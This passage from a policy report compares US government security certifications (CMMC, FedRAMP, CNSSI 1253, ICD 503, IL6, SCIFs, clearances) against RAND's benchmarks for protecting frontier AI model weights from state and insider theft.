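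Level 3 is stricter than SP 800-172 alone in that the department fixed a list of 24 requirements, so contractors can't negotiate a shorter one, and a government team checks the result. But the 24 requirements come from the 2021 edition of SP 800-172. In *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (May 2026), the law firm Wiley advised contractors to plan for the new edition even before the department adopts it.

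The department began phasing CMMC in on November 10, 2025, with self-assessments for Levels 1 and 2. It planned to add outside assessments for Level 2 on November 10, 2026, and Level 3 assessments a year later, and to cover all its contracts from November 10, 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Pentagon Issues Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements for Defense Contractors* notes that the department had the option to include Level 3 in some contracts from the second phase. In May 2026, DIBCAC's director, Nick DelRosso, said at Federal News Network's *Risk & Compliance Exchange 2026* (2026) that companies had already started to request Level 3 assessments and that he expected demand to rise quickly.

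On July 13, 2026, the department stopped the second phase before it began. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, officials told contracting staff to remove requirements for outside Level 2 assessments and DIBCAC's Level 3 assessments from solicitations and existing contracts. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2, DOD CIO Says More* reported that a September 3 memo made the pause binding. On October 27, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems.

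National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* stresses that contractors still have to protect the information, since the suspension changes how the department checks compliance and not the underlying duties. The department still enforces SP 800-171 Revision 2 through self-assessments and some government-led assessments, but contracting staff may not require a Level 3 assessment during the suspension. RAND listed the "future implementation" of Level 3 among its SL3 measures in 2024, and more than two years later the department still hadn't made it a routine requirement.

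The department was worried about cost and about small suppliers leaving the defence industry, so the reasons for the pause have little to do with whether Level 3 works. It cited a Small Business Administration estimate of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment. That is a heavy burden for a small machine shop but trivial for a frontier AI company, which may spend hundreds of times as much training a single model.

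In September, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said of CMMC in general that "compliance doesn't equal security," because an assessment is a check at one point in time, MeriTalk reported. Her criticism is a reason for caution about Level 3 too. Requests for Level 3 assessments only started to arrive in May, and the requirement was suspended in July, so there is little experience from which to judge how well Level 3 systems resist advanced persistent threats.

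### Is the APT the same adversary as OC4 or OC5?

The APT in these requirements is a more serious opponent than the fraudster or the careless employee. The 2020 draft of SP 800-172 (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2020) described it as a highly skilled adversary with enough resources to create its own opportunities for attack. When the first edition came out, Ron Ross of NIST said the safeguards would help protect what "state-level hackers" regard as particularly valuable, including technology and intellectual property (quoted by the security company Tripwire in *NIST SP 800-172 Release Couldn't Come at a Better Time*). A frontier model would fit that description well.

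NIST's description of an advanced persistent threat has no numbers, while RAND's upper budget for an OC5 operation is a hundred times its budget for OC4. Both kinds of attacker are highly skilled and well funded, and so, arguably, is an unusually good criminal group, which RAND would put in OC3.

The two schemes also differ in what they classify. "APT" describes an attacker, while RAND's classes describe operations, so the same intelligence service can run both OC4 and OC5 operations. For example, it might spend a few months trying to break into a parts supplier and several years trying to break into a laboratory that its leaders care about more. NIST would call the service an APT in both cases, so a contractor that meets requirements "against the APT" may be ready for the attack on the supplier but far from ready for the one on the laboratory.

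SP 800-172 and CMMC Level 3 therefore come closer than the High baseline to addressing the same adversaries as RAND's upper levels. Their stated purpose plausibly includes OC4, but it does not commit them to stopping most OC5 operations. RAND placed CMMC Level 3 below SL4, so it evidently expected less of the measure than its title implies.

### NIST's overlays for AI systems

None of these requirements was written with model weights in mind. NIST is developing a series of overlays that would select and adapt SP 800-53 controls for different uses of AI, and it published a concept paper in August 2025. The project covers five use cases, including large language models, AI agents and security controls for AI developers. NIST names model weights among the components that the overlays address.

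So far, the project starts from a lower baseline than FISMA High. In an annotated discussion outline from January, NIST (2026) assumed that the AI systems have a Moderate impact rating and that the organization has already implemented the Moderate baseline. It asked for comments on this assumption and said it intended to revisit it.

The Moderate baseline makes sense for the two examples in the predictive AI outline, a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants' résumés. An error or leak in either could do real harm, but hardly the kind that would follow if a hostile state stole a frontier model.

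An overlay that starts from Moderate can still include stronger controls. The outline's examples include SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", which isn't in any of NIST's three security baselines. An overlay built on Moderate could therefore be stricter than High on preventing exfiltration, which matters most for weights, while lacking other controls that High contains.

NIST planned to publish drafts of the general volume and the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April through June). The overlay for developers was to come later, and NIST hoped to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. When NIST updated the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, on October 20, 2026, the page listed no public draft after the January outline. The update announced a new name because an executive order of September 29 had directed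 agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

The overlay for developers is the most likely to matter for frontier weights, and NIST has not decided whether it will also assume the Moderate baseline. If it does, a developer that rates its weights High for confidentiality will have to add the remaining High controls itself. The High baseline has 83 more controls and enhancements than the Moderate one, and NIST's warning about insiders and APTs would still apply with all of them in place.

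## FedRAMP High authorization for cloud services

An agency that rents a commercial cloud service doesn't control the servers, so it can't secure them itself. FedRAMP requires the provider to implement security controls and an outside assessor to check them, and every agency can then use the same evidence. The High tier includes almost all of the FISMA High baseline and adds 40 controls and enhancements. Some of these address data theft directly, but FedRAMP doesn't require a test close to the scale of a state operation.

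Under its Consolidated Rules for 2026, FedRAMP issues "certifications" instead of authorizations and has replaced its three impact levels with four classes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that Classes B, C and D replace Low, Moderate and High, while Class A is a new transitional class. Most of the new rules don't bind existing services until 2027, so both sets of terms were in use in late 2026. "FedRAMP High" here includes Class D.

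### What FedRAMP adds to the High baseline

FedRAMP's certification rules (2026) list 409 controls and enhancements for Class D, compared with 370 in NIST's High baseline. Many guides still give the older figure of 410, which comes from FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation*. FedRAMP has since removed one control, CA-5, which required a dated plan for fixing each known weakness.

Several of the 40 additions matter for model weights. They include SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", which is in Class D but not Class C, and SI-4(18), under which the provider analyses outgoing traffic for hidden data transfers. Others cover red-team exercises, in which testers imitate a real attacker, and the handling of insider incidents. SC-7(10) sets no limit on how much data may leave, whereas RAND suggests a yearly cap at SL4. Like NIST's High baseline, the Class D list omits two-person approval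 and one-way data links.

FedRAMP used to set most of the values that NIST leaves blank in its controls, which made two High cloud services easier to compare than two High agency systems. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) announced the removal of "the vast majority" of these values, which gives up most of that advantage. FedRAMP argues that providers treated each minimum as a target, so a provider whose commercial service did a task daily would promise to do it only every 30 days if that was the requirement.

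Letting providers set their own control values may work for those that already do more than the minimum, but it doesn't require more from a provider that would have done less. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* keeps a few requirements, such as phishing-resistant login methods, but sets no value for AC-2(12), the control on monitoring accounts for atypical usage. A cloud provider can therefore define atypical usage in a way that misses an intruder who copies the weights during office hours. FedRAMP or an agency may object, but only if a reviewer notices the problem in the provider's paperwork.

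### From application to monitoring

In late 2026, a provider that wanted a new High authorization had to go through an agency. The process, known as Rev5 after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, runs roughly as follows:

1. The provider gets a listing in FedRAMP's public Marketplace and finds an agency to sponsor it.
2. An assessor that FedRAMP recognizes examines the service.
3. The sponsoring agency decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. If so, it signs an authorization to operate and sends the letter to FedRAMP.
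4. The provider applies to FedRAMP. The independent assessment must be less than three months old, and the provider must have checked its own package of evidence within the past seven days.
5. FedRAMP reviews the package and decides whether to certify the service.

The provider hires the assessor and in practice pays for the assessment. This saves taxpayers money, but it gives the assessor a commercial reason not to be too strict. FedRAMP's recognition of assessors and later reviews by officials reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

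Other agencies can then reuse the evidence, but each must still make its own decision. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people inside and outside government believed that a FedRAMP authorization meant the whole government had accepted the risk. The change in terminology from "authorization" to "certification" is meant to correct this. An agency that wanted to put model weights in a certified cloud would still have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, even if other agencies had accepted it for payroll data.

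FedRAMP's own reviewers work from the provider's package, which contains an overview of the service, a record of its security decisions and a sample of the reports it will issue later. The assessor examines the service itself but also relies on documents for some requirements. Each of the 18 control families in the Class D list begins with a requirement for a policy and procedures, which an assessor can check mainly by reading them. A service built on another authorized cloud can rely on that cloud's authorization for the layers underneath. The lightest of the older baselines, for low-risk software, let providers attest to 90 controls, with only 66 tested. FedRAMP's presentation shows no such split for High.

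Dudley and Burke (2026) reported in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, a ProPublica investigation, that FedRAMP authorized a large Microsoft cloud product even though government reviewers could not vouch for its security. Microsoft had failed for years to explain fully how it protects sensitive information as it moves between servers. The case shows that an authorization can rest on less evidence than the published process suggests, though it does not show that the product was insecure.

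After approval, a provider enters what FedRAMP now calls Ongoing Certification, formerly continuous monitoring. The provider keeps looking for weaknesses and reporting them, an independent assessor returns every year, and a provider that stops doing its part loses its certification. FedRAMP found that providers mostly used their scheduled repair plans to live with weaknesses for long periods, so it abolished the plans and now has providers publish a list of "accepted weaknesses" to their customers. This is more candid, but it makes careful reading more important, because one accepted weakness on the path to the weights could matter more than hundreds of working controls.

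### The penetration test and a state attack

The most detailed account of FedRAMP's penetration test is in guidance by FedRAMP (2022). The assessor has to try six routes into the service:

- phishing the provider's administrators and their managers
- attacking the service from the public internet
- moving from a customer's account into the provider's management systems
- moving from one customer's account into another's
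- attacking through a mobile app, if there is one
- attacking through software that customers install on their own machines

Some of the conditions favour the testers by sparing them work that would take a real attacker time. The provider must let the phishing emails through its filters and tell the testers about every point where the service connects to the internet. It also gives them customer accounts with the highest permissions available, and the testers bypass protective devices such as web application firewalls.

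Other conditions favour the provider. It agrees the scope with the assessor, and an official approves the rules in advance, including start and end times and acceptable pretexts for deceiving staff. The assessor may leave out an attack route if it explains why. A provider may refuse a test that involves deceiving its staff, but the assessor must document the reasons. FedRAMP encourages providers to report proposed exercises that "seem too severe" for the service. Testers can skip lower layers that already have a FedRAMP authorization.

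The penetration testing guidance sets no minimum length for a test. It requires a first test no more than six months before the assessment report and another at least every 12 months. The 2026 rules treat penetration testing as part of a broader duty to detect vulnerabilities, and FedRAMP's control guidance no longer gives a frequency or target for the test.

Suppose a test takes five testers three weeks, or 15 person-weeks. RAND's upper estimate for an OC4 operation is 100 people for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks, about 350 times as much. An OC5 operation with 1,000 people over three years would take 156,000 person-weeks, more than 10,000 times as much. Even a test several times larger would be far smaller than either operation.

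State attackers also use different methods from FedRAMP's testers. A state can wait two years for an administrator to get into debt, or tamper with a supplier's product before it reaches the data centre. FedRAMP's test plan template excludes exploiting the provider's relationships with suppliers, customers and partners, and leaves those to the ordinary controls. Coalfire, an assessment firm, noted that the 2022 guidance also dropped a simulated attack from inside the provider's corporate network, which had always been hard to coordinate. Assessors should still consider insider threats, but FedRAMP no longer requires the simulated attack that came closest to imitating one.

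The red-team exercise could go further than the penetration test, because the two are separate. But Schellman's *Recommendations for Self-Managed FedRAMP Red Team Exercises* (2024) explains that the provider may run the exercise itself, as long as the assessor attests to the plan. How much the provider learns could then depend on the skill of its internal team, and a weak team's failure to get in may be little evidence that the system is secure.

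A penetration test is still useful because states also exploit ordinary flaws when they find them. A bad result is strong evidence against a service, but a good result shows only that a small team, working within agreed limits, did not find a serious way in. This is weak evidence that the service could resist an OC4 attacker, and even weaker evidence that it could resist an OC5 attacker.

### What FedRAMP High does not claim

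FedRAMP High is for unclassified information. FedRAMP expects agencies to use certified services inside systems they categorize under FIPS 200, a standard that doesn't apply to national security systems. For example, stackArmor's cloud environment, The Armory, recently received High authorization to host applications that handle "sensitive, unclassified information", according to ExecutiveBiz's *stackArmor Gains FedRAMP High Authorization for The Armory*. This limit doesn't prevent an agency from keeping model weights in such a cloud unless officials classify the weights.

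A High service may also connect to the internet and serve many customers on shared infrastructure. The penetration test is designed for such services, with one route that starts from the public internet and another that requires two customer accounts so that testers can try to cross between them. This design is sensible for selling software to agencies, but it is far from the isolated setup in RAND's SL4 benchmark. A provider could get a service that isolated authorized at High, but a buyer couldn't tell from the High label that it was isolated.

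FedRAMP also doesn't name a class of attacker that a High service must resist. Its guidance gives testers a list of threats that includes ransomware, corporate insiders and foreign adversaries who move through connected networks. Cloud Security Alliance's *FedRAMP Revision 5 Explained* says FedRAMP scored each control by how well it prevents, detects or responds to the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. FedRAMP therefore considered attackers' methods as well as potential harm, but a list of known techniques doesn't specify how much skill, money or time an attacker has, and it can't include methods that are still secret.

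### The 20x reform

In March 2025, FedRAMP launched 20x, a replacement for Rev5. Under 20x, a provider reports measurements against "Key Security Indicators", such as how it restricts network traffic or automates account management, instead of describing in prose how it meets each control. Automated checks confirm the measurements repeatedly to keep the evidence current between annual assessments.

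| | Class B (Low) | Class C (Moderate) | Class D (High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks for each indicator | At least 1, recommended | At least 2, required | At least 4, required |
| History of measurements | Recommended | 6 months | 18 months |
| Status in early November 2026 | Open | Open | Pilot planned |

A new service doesn't have to wait 18 months for a Class D certification. It must be able to collect the measurements and agree to build up the history as it operates.

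In late 2026 the reform did not yet reach the High level in practice. FedRAMP opened applications for Classes B and C on August 31. Will (2026) reported on November 3, in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, that the AI company Perplexity had become the first to receive a full Class C certification. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* notes that FedRAMP had final 20x rules for Classes A, B and C only. FedScoop reported that the Class D pilot would start in the first half of fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 to March 2027).

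FedRAMP plans to stop taking new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, and to keep existing Rev5 certifications active until at least the end of 2028. If the Class D pilot runs late, Rev5 applications could close before the replacement opens, leaving providers seeking High for the first time with no way to apply. FedRAMP could avoid this by postponing the deadline.

Much of the evidence in favour of the reform concerns speed. FedRAMP completed a record 144 authorizations in fiscal year 2025 and cleared its backlog. MeriTalk reported that nearly 100 companies had entered the wider certification pipeline by November 2026. Faster approval matters to agencies that want modern software, but it doesn't make the services harder to break into.

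20x could also plausibly improve security. If an engineer opens a firewall port for a repair and forgets to close it, an annual assessment might find the mistake eight months later, while an automated check could find it the same day. In its recap of the Moderate pilot, FedRAMP reported that providers no longer had to race to finish paperwork just before an audit, and that measurements over time gave users more confidence. But FedRAMP was judging its own pilot, and users' greater confidence doesn't show that the services resist attacks better.

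FedRAMP's own accounts also show these weaknesses. Its *20x Phase 1 Recap* says submissions to the loosely regulated first pilot ranged from extremely high-quality to "terribly confusing". In the Moderate pilot, FedRAMP found that assessors were unsure how deeply and broadly to test. The final rules came later and are stricter, so they may have fixed some of these problems. But *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says providers will still largely define and justify their own security methods under these rules.

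The government then has to judge whether those methods are good enough, and FedRAMP has fewer people to do it. *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (Nextgov/FCW, September 2025) reported that FedRAMP's budget had fallen from $22 million to $11 million and it was down to 28 employees after losing about 50. FedRAMP hopes automation will make up for these losses. It may do so for routine checks, but spotting a badly chosen indicator takes expertise.

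Tony Sager, a computer scientist who worked for the National Security Agency for over thirty years, called what Dudley and Burke uncovered "security theater". He was describing the older, document-heavy process, so supporters of 20x could fairly quote him too. Whether the new process is also security theater depends on what its indicators measure. A check for open ports can't detect a bribed administrator or an unpublished flaw. The four checks for each Class D indicator also aren't comparable to the four independent security layers in RAND's SL4 benchmark, because all four checks can test for the same misconfiguration and miss the same intruder.

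## Accreditation of classified systems, facilities and staff

Classified work requires several approvals. If the government classified a frontier model's weights as TS/SCI and asked the developer to keep working on the model, one official would have to authorize the computers and another the building. The National Security Agency (NSA) would have to approve the encryption on any line leaving the site, and the government would have to investigate every engineer with access. These approvals depend on each other, since a secure building offers little protection against a bribed administrator who works inside it.

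| What needs approval | Main rules | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Computer system | CNSSI 1253, plus ICD 503 at intelligence agencies | The agency's authorizing official |
| Cloud service holding information up to Secret | Impact Level 6 (IL6) | The Defense Information Systems Agency, then the agency that uses the service |
| Room or building for SCI | ICD 705 | An intelligence agency's accrediting official |
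| Links between sites and networks | NSA and CNSS rules | NSA for the devices, the agency for the connection |
| Person | Executive Orders 12968 and 13526 | Government adjudicators |

The published rules put more emphasis on threats from hostile states and insiders than the civilian baselines do, but none of them guarantees that a system will withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

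### CNSSI 1253 and its three ratings

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) published the current edition of its instruction CNSSI 1253, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems*, in 2022. The instruction takes precedence over NIST's documents wherever they differ.

NIST gives each system one baseline, set by its highest rating. CNSS keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate and assigns controls to each, which allows 27 combinations instead of three baselines. In CNSS notation, the model weights described earlier would be H-M-M. The payroll service would become a national security system if it listed undercover officers and officials classified it, and its rating would then be M-H-H.

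CNSS would then require MP-6(1), under which staff verify the destruction of storage media, for the weights because their confidentiality is rated High. It would not require PE-11(1), a backup power supply, because that control is for High availability. The payroll service would need the backup power supply but not the verified destruction. Under NIST's baselines, an agency has to justify each such difference through tailoring.

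Separate ratings suit model weights, but the information's owner has to choose them. NIST's companion guide to information types doesn't cover specific national security information, so an agency would probably have to work out a rating for model weights from general principles. Managers may not later change the rating to justify stricter or looser controls. They have to adjust the controls through tailoring and record the reasons.

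The ratings don't follow the classification levels either. DHS's *National Security Systems Control Guidance* applies the same categorization process to national security systems that hold anything from unclassified to Top Secret and special access programme information. A rating of H-M-M therefore can't be used to tell whether a system holds Secret or Top Secret material.

### Insiders and states in the baselines

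Unlike NIST, CNSS sets its baselines on the assumption that insider threats exist within the organizations concerned and that APTs "are targeting NSS [national security systems] and may already exist within NSS". It added controls because of these assumptions and gives the reason beside each one.

| Control | In NIST's High baseline? | Confidentiality ratings at which CNSS requires it |
|---|---|---|
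| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | No | Low, Moderate, High |
| SC-7(28), no direct connection to a public network | No | Low, Moderate, High |
| PL-8(1), defence in depth | No | Low, Moderate, High |
| AC-2(12), monitor accounts for atypical usage | Yes | Low, Moderate, High |
| SR-9, tamper resistance and detection | Yes | High |
| AC-3(2), two-person approval | No | None |
| AC-4(7), one-way data links | No | None |
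| SI-4(18), search outgoing traffic for hidden transfers | No | None |

Unlike a FedRAMP High service, which may face the internet, these systems can't connect directly to public networks, though they can connect indirectly through other equipment. PL-8(1) comes closest to RAND's independent security layers, since it requires several defences in an attacker's path. But CNSS doesn't specify how many layers are needed or require testers to attack each one separately, as RAND does at SL4 and SL5.

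Even for High confidentiality, the CNSS baselines omit some stronger controls, including continuous guards, hardware-enforced separation and the use of different technologies to stop one flaw from exposing every component. They also omit SI-4(18), which commercial clouds must meet under FedRAMP High.

CNSS intends the baselines to give "the minimal protection that should be provided" against insiders and APTs, not to deal with those threats completely. An OC4 operation might defeat a system with only minimal protection against APTs, and an OC5 operation almost certainly has a better chance.

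CNSS also fills in many of the values that NIST leaves blank. An agency must disable the account of a high-risk individual within 30 minutes, end idle network connections within 15 minutes and install security updates within 30 days. A state that can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack in a week would have about three weeks to use it against an agency that takes the full 30 days. CNSS sets no value for AC-2(12), so each agency decides for itself what counts as atypical usage, even on a classified system.

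The tailoring rules for national security systems are stricter than those for NIST's baselines in one respect. An agency can't cite a lack of money or staff as a reason to remove a control. But the system can still be authorized to operate without the control if the agency documents the gap and the associated risk, and the authorizing official accepts them.

### The overlay for classified information

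CNSS's baselines don't cover classified information, because some national security systems are unclassified. CNSS instead treats classified information as a special condition and puts the extra controls in an overlay. It has other overlays for intelligence information and for links between networks with different security rules.

Agencies include the classified overlay among their working documents. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents* lists a "Classified Systems Overlay" alongside CNSSI 1253 and NIST's publications.

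The baselines leave out several controls written for classified work, including PS-3(1) on clearances for people with access, PE-19(1) on electromagnetic emissions, and SC-8(5) on physically protected cables. Such controls are natural candidates for an overlay, so comparing SL5 with CNSSI 1253 without the overlays would understate the protection of a classified system. CNSS keeps any overlay marked "For Official Use Only" on a restricted website.

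### ICD 503 and the intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies also follow Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The current version, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, was signed on October 25, 2024. It covers systems that handle SCI and other systems that the agencies run mainly with money from the national intelligence budget. It superseded ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Technology Systems Security Risk Management*, a 2015 text that had replaced the word "accreditation" with "authorization".

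ICD 503 mainly governs who may accept risk. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The authorizing official appoints a security assessor, who can't also be the person who approves the system.
2. The assessor examines the system's management, operations and technical controls.
3. The official weighs security against mission needs, budget, schedule, information sharing and civil liberties.
4. The official authorizes the system, authorizes it with conditions or refuses, and gives reasons in writing.

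The official who approves a system must be a government employee, so an AI company's head of security couldn't approve the company's system. The official may delegate some decisions, but not for a system whose breach would have a high impact. For such a system, the official must also notify the intelligence community's chief information officer after accepting a component with high or critical remaining risk. This notice makes a dangerous exception more visible but doesn't prevent it.

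ODNI describes the main goal as protecting an agency's "ability to perform its mission" and tells agencies to accept only the minimum risk needed to do that. An official could reasonably accept some risk of theft for a system that delivers warnings to troops, because refusing to connect it to other networks could lead to deaths. RAND's SL5 benchmark instead puts security ahead of operations, requiring staff to follow the security rules even during an outage.

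ODNI also warns that a risk accepted by one agency is effectively accepted by all, because their systems are connected. Suppose each of the 18 organizations in the intelligence community accepts a 2 percent annual chance that an attacker gains a foothold in its part of a shared network. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one foothold is 1 − 0.98¹⁸, or about 30 percent a year. An attacker with a foothold would not yet have stolen a model, but could use one careless agency's systems to approach another agency's model.

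Agencies should normally accept each other's assessments without repeating the tests. They must accept authorization decisions by Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom for those countries' own systems that handle US intelligence. This avoids duplicate work and speeds up cooperation, but it can leave an agency relying on a system that its own assessors have never tested.

ODNI requires zero trust principles and recognizes that threats exist inside and outside the network, but it doesn't specify a class of attacker that an authorized system must resist. Its standard for protection, like FISMA's, is the risk and magnitude of the harm.

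### Impact Level 6

The Defense Department rates cloud services by Impact Level, and Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers information classified up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency issues a provisional authorization for a service, and the organization that wants to use the service decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for selecting controls, IL6 combines four sets of requirements:

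1. FedRAMP High.
2. CNSSI 1253.
3. The overlay for classified information.
4. FedRAMP+, the department's additions for cloud services.

Where the requirements disagree, the later set in this list takes precedence. Both FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253 include SC-7(10), so IL6 clearly requires preventing exfiltration. Whether IL6 includes SI-4(18) is less clear, because that control is in FedRAMP High but not in the CNSS baselines. IL6 includes it if the sets are cumulative, but might not if CNSS's omission counts as a disagreement and no later set restores it. The catalogue's summary doesn't settle this, and the department's own requirements bind a provider.

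Besides having additional controls, an IL6 service is separate from the provider's public cloud and connects to the department's Secret network, so a remote attacker can't try passwords against it over an ordinary internet connection. But that network still has many legitimate users, and a state that recruits one of them or compromises one of their computers is already inside it.

IL6 does not cover Top Secret or SCI information, so a provider that wanted to hold weights at TS/SCI would need separate approval under the intelligence community's rules.

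### Contractors and the Defense Department's new process

DoD applies the national security baselines more widely than the legal definition of a national security system might suggest. Its guide to cybersecurity for AI systems (DoD, 2025) cites an October 2023 memorandum that requires DoD organizations to use the CNSSI 1253 controls for all their systems. An ordinary DoD payroll system therefore starts from baselines written on the assumption that hostile states are targeting it, whereas the same system at a civilian agency would start from NIST's baselines.

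The AI guide maps known ways of attacking AI systems to controls in CNSSI 1253. It treats the confidentiality and integrity of a model as security concerns, but its suggestions are not a separate AI baseline. Staff choose the suggestions that are appropriate and feasible, and each organization sets its own risk tolerance, so two DoD organizations could both follow the guide and still protect similar weights differently. For missions involving SCI, DoD refers staff to existing defence and intelligence policies.

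In September 2025, the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a replacement for its risk management process. The construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboarding and operations) and relies more on automation and continuous monitoring to find problems while a system is running, instead of waiting for the next review of its paperwork. CSIAC's November 2025 policy chart still listed DoDI 8510.01, the instruction that governs the older process.

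Faster checks would help more against a state that exploits a misconfigured server than against a supplier that has tampered with a chip, because an automated check may depend on that chip. The new process mainly changes how officials reach and review a decision, and they still have to decide how strong an attacker the system should resist.

Contractors that hold classified information follow Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which replaced a Defense Department manual in 2021. The process for their computers resembles the one for government systems. Under the earlier manual, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2020) already told contractors to follow NIST's risk management framework, CNSSI 1253 and a CNSS directive on insider threats.

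The company also needs a facility clearance, a finding that it is eligible for access to classified information. The clearance covers the company's ownership and leadership as well as its premises, and the government may require special arrangements if foreign investors have influence over the business. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company based on a genuine need for access to classified information, so a company can't apply just because it wants better security.

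This limits what an AI developer can do alone. It could hire former intelligence officers, follow every public requirement and build a secure facility, but the government would ordinarily have no reason to accredit that facility because the weights are commercial and unclassified. RAND's SL5 benchmark avoids this problem because it doesn't require accreditation.

### SCIFs and TEMPEST

An agency or contractor may generally store, process and discuss SCI only in a SCIF accredited under ICD 705. The directive dates from 2010, and a much longer set of technical specifications explains how to build a SCIF.

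The accrediting official belongs to an intelligence agency or acts for its head. The Defense Intelligence Agency accredits facilities for much of the Defense Department and its contractors. Before construction, the builder submits a security plan that covers, for example, who may work on the site and how guards will inspect materials. Controls during construction matter because an attacker can hide a listening device in a wall far more easily before the builders close it. The official's staff check the finished facility and its documents before the official accredits it.

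The specifications cover the walls, doors, locks, ducts and soundproofing. They vary with the location and with whether staff lock material in approved containers or leave it in the open. A SCIF in a guarded government compound may need less reinforcement than one in a shared office block, because an intruder must first get past other barriers.

An unoccupied SCIF also needs an intrusion detection system, usually with door switches and motion sensors. In the United States, responders generally must arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm. The limit is 5 minutes if material is stored in the open and the facility lacks outer layers of protection.

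These response times suit paper documents better than model weights on a server. At one gigabyte a second, a thief could copy 300 gigabytes in 5 minutes and 900 gigabytes in 15. Removing the drives could be even faster. CNSS requires national security systems to encrypt all stored information, so stolen drives should be useless without the keys. A running machine that has already decrypted the weights is harder to protect. For weights, stopping an intruder before the alarm, or having the machine lock itself when someone opens it, therefore matters more than shortening the response by a few minutes.

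TEMPEST rules address eavesdropping on electronic equipment from outside the room. Equipment leaks signals through the air and along power lines, pipes and cables, and a nearby receiver may be able to reconstruct information from them. A government-certified specialist assesses the site and recommends countermeasures, which can include keeping public areas at a distance, separating cables that carry unencrypted classified data from other cables, filtering power lines and shielding a room with metal.

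A SCIF doesn't automatically have full shielding, because the specialist takes its location and equipment into account. This is sensible for an office in the middle of a large military base, but a buyer who wants SL5 protection would have to ask which countermeasures the facility has, because accreditation alone doesn't show this.

Many of the rules are hard for outsiders to examine. CSIAC lists a national policy on compromising emanations, with separate instructions on TEMPEST countermeasures for facilities and on a related problem called NONSTOP. The government classifies the detailed emission limits for equipment, so a commercial laboratory can measure whether a server leaks signals but may not know whether the result would satisfy the government.

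### Encryption, cables and cross-domain devices

Agencies use NSA-approved encryption to send classified data over untrusted networks. They can use a device that NSA has certified for classified information or, under NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme, two independent layers of commercial encryption in an approved design. The second layer protects the data if the first has a flaw, and vice versa.

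Such encryption is strong protection against wiretapping, one of the methods a state could use. It protects weights as they travel between machines, but not on the machines themselves, and it doesn't limit how much data passes through. If an intruder controlled an account that was allowed to send the weights, an encrypted link carrying 100 gigabits a second could move a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds. RAND's cap on output addresses this attack.

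Agencies sometimes run unencrypted classified lines between two secure rooms in the same building. They use a protected distribution system, in which hardened conduit, alarms or regular inspections make it difficult to tap the cable unnoticed. CNSS Instruction 7003 covers these systems. They suit a corridor or a campus but not a line to another city, because nobody could watch the whole route.

Cross-domain devices connect networks with different security rules. Suppose a model runs on a Top Secret network and answers questions from analysts on a Secret one. The questions can go up fairly freely, but someone has to make sure the answers coming down contain neither Top Secret information nor pieces of the model.

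A cross-domain device might accept only short text in a fixed format, search it for forbidden content and send doubtful messages to a human reviewer. Another type lets data flow in only one direction, ideally because the hardware has no return path. NSA sets requirements for these devices and has laboratories test them, while officials at the agency using the device approve each installation.

Cross-domain filtering is the part of classified practice most relevant to serving a frontier model to outside users, and it is far more restrictive than an ordinary firewall. But a filter designed for Top Secret reports may not recognize model weights disguised as ordinary text. The CNSS baselines don't require an analysis of such hidden channels, and CNSS leaves cross-domain links to an overlay. A low limit on total output would contain the damage if the filter failed.

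### Clearances and insider threat programmes

Under Executive Order 13526, people can see classified information only if they have a favourable decision on their eligibility (usually called a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information for their work.

Investigators look into an applicant's background, including finances, criminal record, drug use, foreign contacts and honesty on the application form. An investigation for Top Secret goes deeper than one for Secret and typically includes interviews with the applicant and people who know them. Adjudicators then weigh the results to decide whether the applicant is eligible. Debt or a foreign relative could give a foreign intelligence service a way to pressure the applicant, but neither is automatically disqualifying.

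The government used to reinvestigate holders of Top Secret clearances about every five years and holders of Secret clearances about every ten. It has largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which automated checks look for new arrests, financial trouble and other warning signs. The government may now learn within weeks, instead of years, that an administrator has fallen deeply into debt.

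Continuous vetting works less well against the planted candidates that RAND's experts expected from OC5 operations. Such a candidate could have a clean record, pay every bill on time and hide any contact with the foreign intelligence service. Investigators might still find inconsistencies in the candidate's past, but the state would have chosen and trained the candidate to pass the investigation.

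Applying the need-to-know principle can reduce the harm. A cleared engineer who repairs cooling equipment has no need to read the weights, and a researcher may need to run a model but not copy it. However, someone has to enforce these distinctions in the software, and they are not enforced if every administrator can grant access to every file.

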